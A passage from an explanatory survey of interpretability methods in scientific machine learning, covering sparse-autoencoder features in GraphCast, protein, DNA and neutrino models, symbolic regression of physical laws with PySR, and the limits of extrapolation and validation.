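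A large dictionary allows for many specialised directions, and the limit on active features restricts how many the autoencoder can combine at once. But training rewards only accurate, sparse reconstruction, so the directions it produces may not be the ones the network uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies of language models, cites a test on artificial data made from 128 known directions. An autoencoder of this type recovered 98.4% of them with *k* = 20 but only 23.4% with *k* = 50. In a real forecasting model the true directions are unknown, so researchers can't use this comparison to choose *k*.

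### Features inside GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the eighth of GraphCast's 16 processing layers. The training data contained 2.39 billion sets of 512 activations, drawn from four decades of weather at six-hour intervals. The dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 features, with 32 active at any given mesh point.

The researchers looked for a cyclone feature by fitting a separate one-variable probe to each autoencoder feature, using cyclone maps labelled by volunteers. The best feature had an F1 of 0.48, while the best single neuron had 0.01. The feature was active in all the major cyclone regions and followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida. But a single neuron is a weak baseline if the network spreads information over many neurons, and a probe that combined all 512 neurons might also have detected cyclones well. The comparison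 shows that the autoencoder gathered scattered information into one feature, but not that detecting cyclones required the autoencoder.

The advantage was much smaller for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air. One neuron reached an F1 of 0.30, better than the best feature from one of the autoencoders. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that these rivers are easy to detect because they correlate strongly with water vapour. No feature in any dictionary scored above about 0.1 for blocking, in which a stationary weather pattern obstructs the usual flow of air.

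MacMillan and Ouellette found the two sea-ice features differently, by searching among features with a strong yearly cycle. One followed the extent of Arctic ice and the other the extent of Antarctic ice. Since GraphCast receives no ice data, they suggest that it infers the extent from other variables. But sea ice also has a strong yearly cycle, so this search was almost guaranteed to find some agreement with it.

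Some features reflect the structure of GraphCast's mesh rather than the weather. The mesh starts as a 20-sided solid whose triangular faces are repeatedly divided into four. Points from the early stages keep long-distance connections that their neighbours lack, and certain features are active mainly at those points. MacMillan and Ouellette could recognise these grid-locked features because they knew the mesh. In a network with a less familiar design, researchers could mistake a similar pattern for a discovery about geography.

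The other features the researchers named correspond to known phenomena, such as the tropical rain belt, heating over deserts and the daily cycle over rainforests. They hope later research will find new physical mechanisms. The sea-ice result is a new claim about GraphCast, not about the ice itself.

### Features in protein and DNA models

Biologists had looked inside protein language models before sparse autoencoders became common. Many of these models compute attention weights, which determine how much each residue draws on every other residue. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that up to 63% of the high-confidence weights in one analysis connected residues close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance, but cautions that this correlation does not prove that the model relies on structure.

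In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of ESM-2, expanding the 320 neurons in each of its six layers to about 10,000 features. They compared the neurons and features with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a protein database, and counted a match when F1 exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched an annotation, compared with up to 46 neurons. These totals exaggerate the difference because there were about 32 times as many features as neurons. In the best layers, about a quarter of the features matched, compared with about a seventh of the neurons. The features also covered up to 143 kinds of annotation, while the neurons covered 15, which is a better argument for the autoencoder than the number of matches.

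Simon and Zou's method of calculating F1 also favours narrow features, because it counts a domain as found if the feature marks any part of it. One feature responded to just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase, an enzyme domain hundreds of residues long. Its recall was 1.0 by this method, but would be 0.011 if calculated over individual residues. The method is reasonable when the aim is to recognise a domain, but a high score does not mean that the feature marks the whole domain.

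Features that match Swiss-Prot labels are rediscoveries of what the database already contains. Fewer than 20% of the features had a match. Simon and Zou report that some of the unmatched features are also coherent, including a group that responds to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars. That enzyme family was already known, so the group fills a gap in the labels but isn't a new biological finding.

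To describe each feature without a match, they gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of 40 proteins that activated the feature to different degrees and asked it to write a description. They then used the descriptions of 1,200 features to predict how strongly each feature would respond to proteins, and compared the predictions with measurements. This checks whether a description fits its feature, but it can't establish that the feature corresponds to anything biologists would want to name.

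Simon and Zou also use the features to propose missing database annotations. If a feature closely matches an annotation but also activates on a protein that lacks it, the database may be incomplete. The activation may also be a false positive, so each proposal needs separate evidence, such as an entry in another database or a laboratory test of the protein's function.

One set of features can contain both known and possibly new findings. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examined a model trained to predict the melting temperature of nanobodies, the temperature at which these small antibody fragments lose their shape. Features associated with high stability marked disulfide bonds and a group of four residues, both already known to be important. They also marked residues with no known stabilising role. Experts interpreted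 these features by hand, and the study describes the new residues as candidates. Replacing one of them and measuring the melting temperature would directly test whether it stabilises the nanobody.

Evo 2 is a far larger network. According to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*, it has up to 40 billion parameters, can read a million letters of DNA at once, and was trained on more than 9.3 trillion letters from all domains of life. Goodfire and Arc Institute released a sparse autoencoder that turns 4,096 activations from the 7-billion-parameter version into 32,768 features. The Evo 2 researchers reported a feature that responds to prophages, viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. Biologists have long known about prophages, so this is another rediscovery, although the network was given no labels for them.

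*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) searched the same dictionary for features that might help flag dangerous genetic material. It found some that were consistently more active in the relevant regions, but used the same data to select and display them. Some of the 32,768 features would stand out by chance, so the study describes the ones it found as candidates that have not been independently validated. It did measure the performance of a supervised linear probe, which reached an AUROC of 0.888 for antimicrobial resistance.

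### The same search in an untrained network

Features can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing, as the daily and yearly cycles in an untrained GraphCast showed. Random parameters distort the patterns in the data without destroying them, so an autoencoder can still find them. Researchers therefore repeat the analysis on an untrained or scrambled copy of the network and discount any features that also appear there.

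When Simon and Zou applied the control to ESM-2 by shuffling its parameters, the number of features matching Swiss-Prot annotations fell to zero, but hundreds still corresponded to individual amino acids. A feature that responds to a particular enzyme's binding site is therefore evidence of learning, but one that responds to the amino acid cysteine is not. For GraphCast, MacMillan and Ouellette compared maps of the 20 most active features in the trained and untrained networks. The untrained network's maps mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's maps looked more like weather. This comparison relies on visual judgement. Measuring the F1 of the untrained network's best cyclone feature would give a firmer answer.

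Lamsiyah and colleagues cite research on language models in which trained and randomised networks had similar overall interpretability scores in several settings, so a high average score is poor evidence that a network has learned anything. Testing against specific biological or meteorological labels is more useful because an untrained network can fail the test.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

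Autoencoder training starts from random numbers, so a different seed can produce a different dictionary for the same network. This is a problem if researchers want to treat features as the network's own concepts. Liu and colleagues, whose study of cyclones in GraphCast followed MacMillan and Ouellette's, trained five autoencoders on the eighth layer and compared their features with official storm records from 2018 and 2019.

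Every dictionary had a feature that followed cyclones, but the F1 score of the best such feature ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across dictionaries. Its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308, so some dictionaries had one clear cyclone feature and others had at least two of similar quality. The dictionary that Liu and colleagues examined in most detail had the highest F1 and the largest lead. Studying only that dictionary would have made the cyclone feature seem more distinct than it usually is.

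They argue that the general organisation is more stable than the individual features. To measure it, they took the four features in each dictionary that best matched cyclone positions and calculated an effective number

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²)

where each p is one feature's share of the total score. N is 1 if a single feature has the whole score and 4 if all four share it equally. For position, it ranged from 3.08 to 3.94, so several features consistently contributed. For the shape of the storm's pressure field, it ranged from 1.16 to 2.88, which is much of the possible range. The claim of a recurring organisation is therefore well supported for position but rather loose for pressure. Liu and colleagues also chose to use four features after inspecting one of the dictionaries, and did not test other numbers.

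Training five autoencoders on every layer revealed a more striking pattern. In the first seven layers, the leading feature typically overlapped better with the storm's current position. From the eighth layer onward, it overlapped better with the storm's position six hours later, the time GraphCast forecasts. This result does not depend on matching features between dictionaries, and it suggests roughly where in the network the representation of the storm shifts from its current position to its future one.

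Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that unstable features can lie within a reproducible subspace, which different dictionaries split into different features. Seed dependence is a more serious problem for claims about which categories the network itself uses than for features used only to generate hypotheses. If a feature leads a biologist to a stabilising residue, the laboratory result is valid whether or not a dictionary trained from another seed contains that feature.

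### Strengthening and weakening a feature

A feature that follows cyclones may still have no effect on the forecast. To find out, MacMillan and Ouellette changed its strength in the middle of the computation:

new activations = old activations + γ × feature strength × feature direction

With γ = 0.1 the feature is 10% stronger, and with γ = −0.5 it is half as strong. The formula leaves everything else unchanged, including the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If the autoencoder's reconstruction had replaced the activations, its errors would also have altered the forecast.

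They started a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida on 28 August 2021, as the storm was about to intensify rapidly, and made the same change at each of the forecast's 40 steps. Stronger settings produced faster winds and lower central pressure, and weaker settings did the reverse. The storm kept roughly the same path and died out over land, except with the largest increase, 50%, which produced a runaway storm. Other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

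The next question was whether the altered storms were physically possible. One check used hydrostatic balance, the relation between the temperature of a layer of air and its thickness, and another used conservation of mass. Both held about as well as could be expected for all but extreme changes. A third check was specific to cyclones, where the inward pull of the pressure difference has to balance the outward effects of the circling wind:

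g × (slope of the pressure surface) = v²/r + f v

Here g is gravity, v is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 28° north and 50 km from the centre, the pressure surface must rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre for a wind of 50 metres per second, and by about 7.8 for a wind of 60 metres per second. When the researchers made intermediate changes to the feature, the wind and pressure in GraphCast's forecasts still followed this relation, even though the feature was the only internal signal they had altered.

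This is good evidence that the forecast depends on the feature, but not that the feature contains the physics of a cyclone. MacMillan and Ouellette note that the feature might respond only to strong rotation in the air, and strengthening a rotation signal could also strengthen a storm. They add that later layers may correct an unnatural disturbance. In that case, the physically consistent result would reflect what the rest of the network has learned.

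Interventions can mislead us about which parts of a network produced its output. Parts can back each other up, like the paired sites in DNA, so removing one that the network normally uses may change nothing. Conversely, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a language model's answer by activating a route the model had not been using, so the edit did not show how the model had arrived at its original answer.

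The features most strongly correlated with a concept also don't reliably have the largest effect on the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, asked a language model to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that ranked first by association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, predictions based on gradients were right about whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases where it had an effect, compared with 17–35% for predictions based on correlation.

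The kind of change matters as well, especially for forecasters. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, studied a network that predicts the regular swirls behind a cylinder in a flowing fluid. Such a network can predict the right swirls but gradually fall out of step with the real flow. Making single features stronger or weaker had no effect or badly damaged the forecast. The researchers then looked for pairs of features, a and b, that rise and fall a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine, and rotated each pair by an angle φ:

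new a = a cos φ − b sin φ, new b = a sin φ + b cos φ

This moves the oscillation forward or back in time without changing its size. The shift reduced the squared error by 26.1% with autoencoder features, 16.0% with principal components (directions in which the activations vary most), and 4.1% with the raw activations. The target was the network's own forecast shifted in time, so the experiment tests control of the forecast's timing rather than correction of a real delay. The result also means that a feature may seem unimportant when scaled but still matter for the timing.

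### One feature, two tasks

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) applies stricter controls than the weather and protein studies. It examines PolarBERT, a network for IceCube, a neutrino detector made of light sensors frozen into Antarctic ice. PolarBERT first learned to predict hidden sensors and the total charge, a measure of how much light an event produced. It was then trained further to estimate the direction a neutrino came from. It condenses each event into 256 numbers, from which a small output network calculates the direction. All the events were simulated, so the true directions were known.

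The autoencoder had 1,024 features, with 16 active on average. The team divided a million events into five separate sets to avoid choosing and testing features on the same events. A feature became a candidate if it matched a physical property in one set. It then had to match that property in another set, and still match it when the two groups of events being compared were alike in brightness, direction and number of light pulses. Finally, the team removed or overwrote the feature and compared the effect with that of 20 similar changes to features that were active about equally often.

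The best feature responded to bright events with few pulses of the most noise-prone kind. Its AUROC was 0.91, falling to 0.79 when the events were otherwise alike. But removing it raised the average error in direction by only 0.03°, about as much as removing an unrelated feature. Replacing all 256 numbers in this layer with their averages changed the predicted direction by 56°, so the output network depends on the layer.

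The team then trained a second output network on the same 256 numbers to predict how large the error in direction would be. It used the features that the first had ignored:

| Features removed | Change in direction error | Change in predicted error* |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, clean events | +0.03° | × 1.36 |
| 194 features more active in clean events | −0.02° | × 2.18 |
| 135 features more active in noisy events | −0.01° | × 0.92 |

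*Factor applied to one plus the predicted error in degrees.

Information can therefore be unused in one task and used in another, so a claim that a network "uses" a feature has to specify the output. The second network also helped the team select events. When they kept the 20% with the lowest predicted error, the median error was 3.2°, compared with 20.2° when they kept the brightest 20%. A linear regression on the 256 numbers did equally well, so the autoencoder was not needed for this improvement, although it helped explain it.

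In this network, the features that were easy to name had little influence on the predicted direction, but one other feature affected it strongly. Removing that feature increased the error by 15.0° in bright, clean events, and strengthening it also made the predictions worse. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues could not give it a clear physical meaning. Its average strength rose with brightness, but it hardly distinguished bright events from dim ones.

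The validated features all represent quantities that physicists already measure. The dictionary also contained unexpected candidates, including 61 features that varied with horizontal direction and 207 that varied strongly with vertical angle, but no individual candidate passed the controls. The horizontal patterns probably reflect an uneven distribution of events in the sample.

Repeating the work with four seeds exposed further weaknesses. A feature for bright, clean events appeared in all four dictionaries but passed all the controls in only three, and a feature for noisy events passed in only one. The conclusion that the direction network does not use the bright-event feature held in all four.

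### From a label to an explanation

Probes find only what their users look for. Autoencoders only partly solve this problem, because their features come without labels and people usually name them by comparing them with things they already know. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues could not match most of their 1,024 features to any concept they tested. An autoencoder can also miss information that a probe finds. In PolarBERT, a linear probe separated events with large and small errors at an AUROC of 0.925, but no single autoencoder feature passed the tests for this distinction. A feature for depth in the ice reached 0.986 in the second layer, but no feature in the final layer passed the tests for depth. Failing to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

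A feature's label is best treated as a prediction about when the feature will be active. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing the label on difficult negative cases as well as on the examples that suggested it. For a cyclone feature, the negative cases would include strong storms outside the tropics, which also have low pressure and rotating winds. If the feature responded equally to those storms, "cyclone" would be the wrong label.

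Even an accurate label doesn't explain how the network computes the feature or what later layers do with it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes showing that a part matters from explaining what it does. Its example is the zebra finch, whose song is disrupted when one brain region is suddenly silenced but recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream, so the first experiment alone would exaggerate the region's role.

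To explain how GraphCast predicts a hurricane, researchers would need to find which winds, temperatures and earlier features activate the cyclone feature, and then follow its effects through the remaining layers. MacMillan and Ouellette propose this as the next step. Even a complete explanation of GraphCast's prediction would be only a hypothesis about real storms.

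## Turning a network into an equation

A label such as "cyclone feature" describes when part of a network is active. An equation contains the whole calculation, so anyone can test it on new data without the network. Researchers usually find one with symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of measurements or the outputs of a trained network.

### How the search works

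Kepler did something similar by hand. He looked for patterns in thirty years of planetary observations and found that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes PySR, a free program that automates the search:

1. The program creates small random formulas, such as 3.2 + x. By default it works with 40 separate populations of 1,000 formulas each.
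2. It draws a few formulas at random from a population and usually picks the one with the best score.
3. It copies the winner and changes the copy, for instance by turning a plus sign into a multiplication sign or by exchanging a piece with another formula.
4. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population. Replacing the oldest rather than the least accurate helps to stop the search from settling too early on one kind of formula.
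5. From time to time, the program simplifies the algebra, adjusts the constants to fit the data and copies good formulas from one population to another.

Throughout the search, the program keeps the most accurate formula at each level of complexity. By default, complexity is the number of variables, constants and operations in the formula. The user receives a list of these formulas, which shows how much each extra symbol improves accuracy.

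Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, print such a list for a simulated force that weakens with distance r as 1/r. Here are some of its rows, where m₂ is the mass of the particle exerting the force, and Δx and Δy are its distances in two directions:

| Complexity | Formula | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −8.71Δx / r | 68.3 |
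| 8 | −34.8Δx / r² | 31.2 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx / r² | 7.93 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² | 2.48 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² | 0.47 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² − 0.238 | 0.42 |
| 22 | (4.53m₂Δy − 1.53Δx − 15.0m₂Δx) / r² − 0.209 | 0.38 |

The formula with complexity 16 has the correct form. Dividing Δx or Δy by r gives a direction, and dividing by r again makes the force weaken as 1/r. Longer formulas are only slightly more accurate, and their extra terms mostly fit small errors.

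Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula on the list that gives the largest fall in the logarithm of the error per added symbol. This rule works here but can choose a formula that is too short. From their list for a 1/r² force, it selects −142m₂Δy/r³, which has an average error of 160, over a longer formula that includes both directions and has an error of 18. Both formulas depend on distance in the right way, but a user who looked only at the selected one would miss the Δx term.

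### Fitting one part at a time

The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with their length. Suppose a result has the form f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + …), and finding either f or g takes a billion attempts. Searching for both together could take a billion times a billion attempts, while searching for them separately would take two billion. Raw data contain only the final result, so they don't allow separate searches. In a network with the same structure, one part approximates f and another approximates g, and researchers can record the inputs and outputs of each. When Cranmer and colleagues instead gave a search program the raw data for six particles, it returned a formula that fitted badly and made no physical sense.

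Their own network was a graph network, which treats particles as points joined by lines. One function takes the properties of two particles and computes a message of up to 100 numbers. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second function, φ, computes the particle's acceleration from the total.

Training does not require the messages to be forces, but in some circumstances they have to be. Forces from two neighbours add up, so a network that always predicts the right acceleration must satisfy

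φ(message 1 + message 2) = φ(message 1) + φ(message 2)

A linear function has this property, so each message must be the force, possibly rotated or stretched. This argument works only if the message has no more components than the force, because with more, the network can encode the force in many other ways.

Cranmer and colleagues therefore added a term to the training error that penalized large messages, so that message components the network did not need shrank toward zero. They tried this on four kinds of force, each in two and three dimensions. With the penalty, symbolic regression recovered six of the eight force laws, all but the two for the force between electric charges. Without the penalty, it recovered none, although the network's prediction errors were at most about a third higher and sometimes lower. When they restricted each message to as many numbers as the simulation had dimensions,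 it recovered all eight.

The design supplied much of each answer. The network models particles as acting on each other in pairs, with effects that add up. Its inputs include the masses and charges, and the search starts with the distance r already calculated. The data determined how the force depends on these quantities.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried the method on a problem with no known formula. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is. Their data came from one simulated universe with 215,854 halos. After training, only one of the 100 message components varied noticeably, so the network had reduced each neighbour's contribution to a single number. Symbolic regression then gave

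excess density = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

e = sum over neighbours of (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆d)^C₇)

where M is the halo's mass, Mⱼ a neighbour's mass, d the distance between them, and C₁ to C₇ are fitted constants. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula that adds up the masses within 20 distance units. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, describes the discovery of this formula as remarkable.

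The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because Cranmer and colleagues chose the radius of 20 in the hand-designed formula themselves, and that formula has three fitted constants instead of seven. The two formulas also behave similarly, because the fitted value of C₇, 20.3, makes a neighbour's influence drop sharply at a certain distance. A neighbour 10% inside that distance has about 89% of its maximum weight, and one 10% outside has about 13%. The new formula therefore also adds up the matter within a nearly sharp boundary, but its radius comes from fitting the data. A fairer test would also fit the radius in the hand-designed formula. The new formula describes a simulation, so astronomers would still need to compare it with observations.

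### Gravity from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions at 30-minute intervals and kept another three years for validation.

This network has more physics built in. For each pair of bodies, it computes one force and applies it to both in opposite directions, as Newton's third law requires. It then adds up the forces on each body and divides the total by a number that serves as the body's mass, following Newton's second law. Lemos and colleagues fixed the Sun's mass at 1 and fitted the other masses during training, along with the rest of the network.

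PySR then tested more than 100 million formulas against 500 of the network's forces. The best-scoring formula had the form of Newton's law of gravity, with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r². It predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted away from the true orbits after several months. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force function with the formula and refitted the masses, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The estimates were worst for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as small moons and the moonless planets Mercury and Venus. As in the simulated solar systems, a small body's own orbit hardly depends on its mass, so its mass can be estimated only from its pull on other bodies.

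Lemos and colleagues say they could not have recovered the law without Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that gravity works the same way in every direction. Expressing distances as logarithms also helped. From the data, they recovered the masses, the gravitational constant, and the force's dependence on both masses and on the inverse square of distance. The orbit transformer that produced nonsensical force laws had none of this built-in structure.

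Newton's law also helped to produce the data. They come from HORIZONS, a NASA service that provides positions astronomers have calculated by fitting equations of motion to observations. A physics-based model helps to produce ERA5 in much the same way.

### A formula for rogue waves

A rogue wave is more than twice as high as the significant wave height, a standard measure of how rough the sea is. In *Machine-Guided Discovery of a Real-World Rogue Wave Model*, Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum (2023) looked for a formula for the probability of such waves. They used records from 158 buoys off US coasts and territories, which had measured 1.4 billion waves over more than 700 combined years. To make the data manageable, they divided the waves into groups of 100 and recorded the highest in each.

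The researchers used existing theory to list properties of the sea that might cause rogue waves, then trained 24 networks on different selections from the list. To detect accidental patterns, they retrained each network on 14 subsets of the data, such as summer, winter, deep water and shallow water, and on the validation data as a whole. If a network has found a real cause, its predictions should change little from one subset to another. Networks with more inputs predicted better, but their predictions also changed more. The network they chose had five inputs. Its predictive score was about 8% lower than the best network's, but its predictions changed by a third less.

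PySR then turned this network into a formula for the probability P that a wave is a rogue wave:

P = exp(−12 + 3.8c − ½ ln s + 66ε² − √ε − 0.23ε / (Db))

Here c measures how closely crests and troughs match in size, s is the spread of wave directions in radians, ε is the steepness of the waves, D is the water depth relative to the wavelength, and b is the width of the range of wave frequencies. For c = 0.88, s = 0.23, ε = 0.008, D = 0.6 and b = 0.14, the formula gives P = 0.00033, or about one wave in 3,000. The network gives the same figure and ranks these conditions among the most dangerous. For the safest seas, it gives a probability of about one in 100,000.

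The first part of the formula agrees with existing theory. Tayfun's earlier formula has the exponent −16/(1 + c), which is close to −12 + 4c when c is near 1. Häfner and colleagues obtained −12 + 3.8c without putting Tayfun's formula into the network, although they had chosen c as an input because of such theories. The term for the spread of directions has no direct counterpart in existing quantitative theory. The last term lowers the predicted chance of a rogue wave as waves get steeper in shallow water, probably because the tallest ones break.

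Häfner and colleagues tested the formula on buoys not used for training or selection. It predicted better than four theoretical models under all the conditions they examined except shallow seas with strongly distorted waves. The network was slightly better than the formula throughout. These tests are good evidence that the formula works at new locations. But the new buoys were of the same kind, so the tests could not detect errors that all the buoys share. Häfner and colleagues say the −√ε term might come from the sensors rather than the sea. They also had too little data on wind, currents and the shape of the seabed, any of which can matter locally.

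Häfner and colleagues selected the formula by hand from the list that PySR produced by symbolic regression, requiring all five inputs and at least two terms containing steepness. They had good physical reasons for these requirements, but it is therefore not a discovery that the formula contains those inputs. They suggest testing the formula in real forecasts, since ECMWF's operational rogue-wave forecast did not account for the match between crests and troughs.

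Researchers can also run the search without training a network first. *Discovering Boundary Equations for Wave Breaking using Machine Learning* (2024) reports a new equation for how the water surface moves, including the moment when a wave breaks. The data came from detailed simulations, so the equation still needs testing on real waves.

### Unexpected forces in a dusty plasma

A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with small solid particles floating in it, as in Saturn's rings. The particles pick up negative charge and repel each other. The gas weakens, or screens, this repulsion over a typical distance called the screening length. Ions streaming past each particle also leave a region of positive charge below it, which can attract other particles. Two particles can therefore exert unequal forces on each other, so a network with Newton's third law built in would be wrong here.

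Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, filmed 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, in five experiments. They used three networks to explain each sphere's horizontal acceleration:

acceleration = effects of the other spheres + effect of the surroundings − drag × velocity

The first network computes the effect of one sphere on another, the second the effect of the surroundings, and the third the drag. On held-out data, the R-squared was above 0.99 in every experiment. As Yu and colleagues point out, this checks only the total, so one network's error could cancel another's.

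To check the parts separately, Yu and colleagues estimated each sphere's mass in two ways. One estimate used the drag, which depends on the sphere's diameter and so gives its mass if its density is known. The other used the force between spheres, because the same force accelerates a heavier sphere less. The two estimates agreed closely. An error that moved some of the force from one network to another would probably have made them disagree. The estimates are not completely independent, because the networks trained together on the same films and the researchers used spheres of known size to set the scale.

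Yu and colleagues did not search for a new formula. They fitted the first network's output to a standard one for screened repulsion between two spheres at the same height:

force = (A/d) × (1/d + 1/λ) × e^(−d/λ)

Here d is the distance between the spheres, λ is the screening length, and A is proportional to the product of their charges. The fit was good but not perfect, and the constants disagreed with common assumptions in two ways.

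The screening length, λ, should depend only on the gas, but it varied by almost a factor of three and was greater for larger spheres. An earlier experiment had found a similar increase. Yu and colleagues suggest that λ increases with sphere size because the standard formula leaves out the positive regions below the spheres. If so, the screening itself need not depend on size.

The other disagreement was about charge. In the simplest theory, all spheres at the same height reach the same voltage, so charge is proportional to diameter and therefore to mass^(1/3). Yu and colleagues found exponents from 0.30 to 0.80. Doubling the mass would raise the charge by 26% in the simple theory, but by 74% with an exponent of 0.80. Yu and colleagues could not explain why the exponent increased with gas pressure. The obvious explanation, collisions between ions and gas atoms, should lower the exponent instead.

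To check whether the method could have caused these results, they simulated spheres that obeyed the simple theory. The networks recovered the masses and charges well, so the unusual exponents are probably real. However, the method made the screening length 35% too short when the simulation included the positive regions, which is another reason to interpret that result cautiously. The link with pressure is also less certain than the exponents. Three of the five experiments used the same pressure, and the other two each used a different one. The number of spheres and the state of the plasma also varied. Repeating the experiment with the same spheres and changing only the pressure would test the link directly.

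*Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (2026), a study of unequal forces between charged particles, cites this work under its later title, *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*. The citation shows that other physicists know of the result, but does not confirm it.

### Formulas outside their range

A formula can fit its data well and still be wrong. Suppose the true law is 1/r², but all the measurements lie between r = 0.9 and r = 1.1. A straight line fits them almost as well:

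| r | 1/r² | 3 − 2r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.235 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.826 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.444 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | −1 |

Within the measured range, the line 3 − 2r is never more than about 3% away from the true formula, 1/(r × r), so errors of that size in the data would hide the difference. But at r = 2, the line gives −1 where the true value is 0.25, which would turn an attraction into a repulsion. Preferring shorter formulas doesn't help, because both have a complexity of five when written with only basic arithmetic.

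One measurement at r = 2 would be enough to choose between the two formulas, so the range of the data can matter more than the amount. The Earth's distance from the Sun varies by less than 2% either way. Over that range the formulas differ by less than 0.1%, and the force on the Earth alone would hardly distinguish them. Lemos and colleagues had a far wider range of distances, from moons close to their planets to Neptune.

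Researchers can use a network to compute the force at any distance, but its predictions are unreliable beyond the range of its training data. Cranmer and colleagues note that a common type of network extrapolates in straight lines outside that range. A formula fitted to those predictions would describe how the network extrapolates rather than how the force behaves.

The rogue-wave formula has this problem in at least two places. The approximation −12 + 4c is good near c = 1, but at c = 0.5 it gives a probability about twice as high as Tayfun's original expression. The term −½ ln s makes the probability grow without limit as the spread of wave directions approaches zero. The buoys had recorded almost no seas with a spread below 0.2 radians, so the data did not rule this out. Häfner and colleagues suggest replacing the term with (1 − s)/(1 + s), which differs from it by about 5% over the relevant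 range but stays finite at zero. The two versions fit the data almost equally well, so the only reason to prefer one is its behaviour outside the data.

Units can also cause mistakes. The rogue-wave formula takes the spread in radians, and entering degrees makes the probability 7.6 times too low. Units also help check whether a formula makes sense. In 3 − 2r, the 2 must have units that cancel those of r, and a physicist would ask what it represents. A constant that matches an independent value is evidence for the formula. Examples are the gravitational constant in the solar-system study and the 3.8 that is close to Tayfun's 4.

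The best test is to keep part of the range out of the fitting altogether. Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest 20% of halos, trained a new graph network on the rest and obtained a dark-matter formula of the same form:

| Average error | Halos used in fitting | Densest halos, left out |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network was more accurate than the formula within the range, but outside it the network's error more than doubled, while the formula's hardly changed. This is one example from one simulation, and a wrong formula such as 3 − 2r would have failed the same kind of test. Lemos and colleagues say that their formula, unlike their network, should work even for galaxies because it is correct. They could say this because astronomers had already tested Newton's law far beyond the 31 bodies in the study's data. The formulas for rogue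 waves and dark matter had not been tested that far beyond their data.

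## Testing whether people can learn what the model has found

Researchers can't turn everything a network learns into a short formula. The difference between two kinds of face, or two kinds of retina, may be spread over a whole image. People learn such differences well from examples, so researchers can also test an extraction by teaching it to people. If people who are shown the pattern can then do a task that only the network could do before, the researchers have extracted something that people can learn.

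*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) mentions a precedent that did not involve a neural network. Professionals need years of experience to tell male day-old chicks from female ones. The psychologists Biederman and Shiffrar identified a simple distinguishing feature that was hard to find but easy to apply. After they explained it to novices, the novices did about as well as the professionals.

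A teaching experiment needs a measure of what people can do before the teaching and another afterwards, on new cases, because learners may simply remember the answers to old ones. It also needs a group that practises without being taught the pattern. People get better at most tasks by doing them, especially if someone tells them after each attempt whether they were right. The effect of the teaching is then

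effect = (after − before) for the taught group − (after − before) for the practice group

If the taught group improved from 50% to 65% and the practice group from 50% to 60%, teaching the pattern would account for only 5 of the taught group's 15 points. Even a large effect would not show that the network uses the pattern, because learners could succeed with a pattern that the network does not use.

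### Male and female retinas

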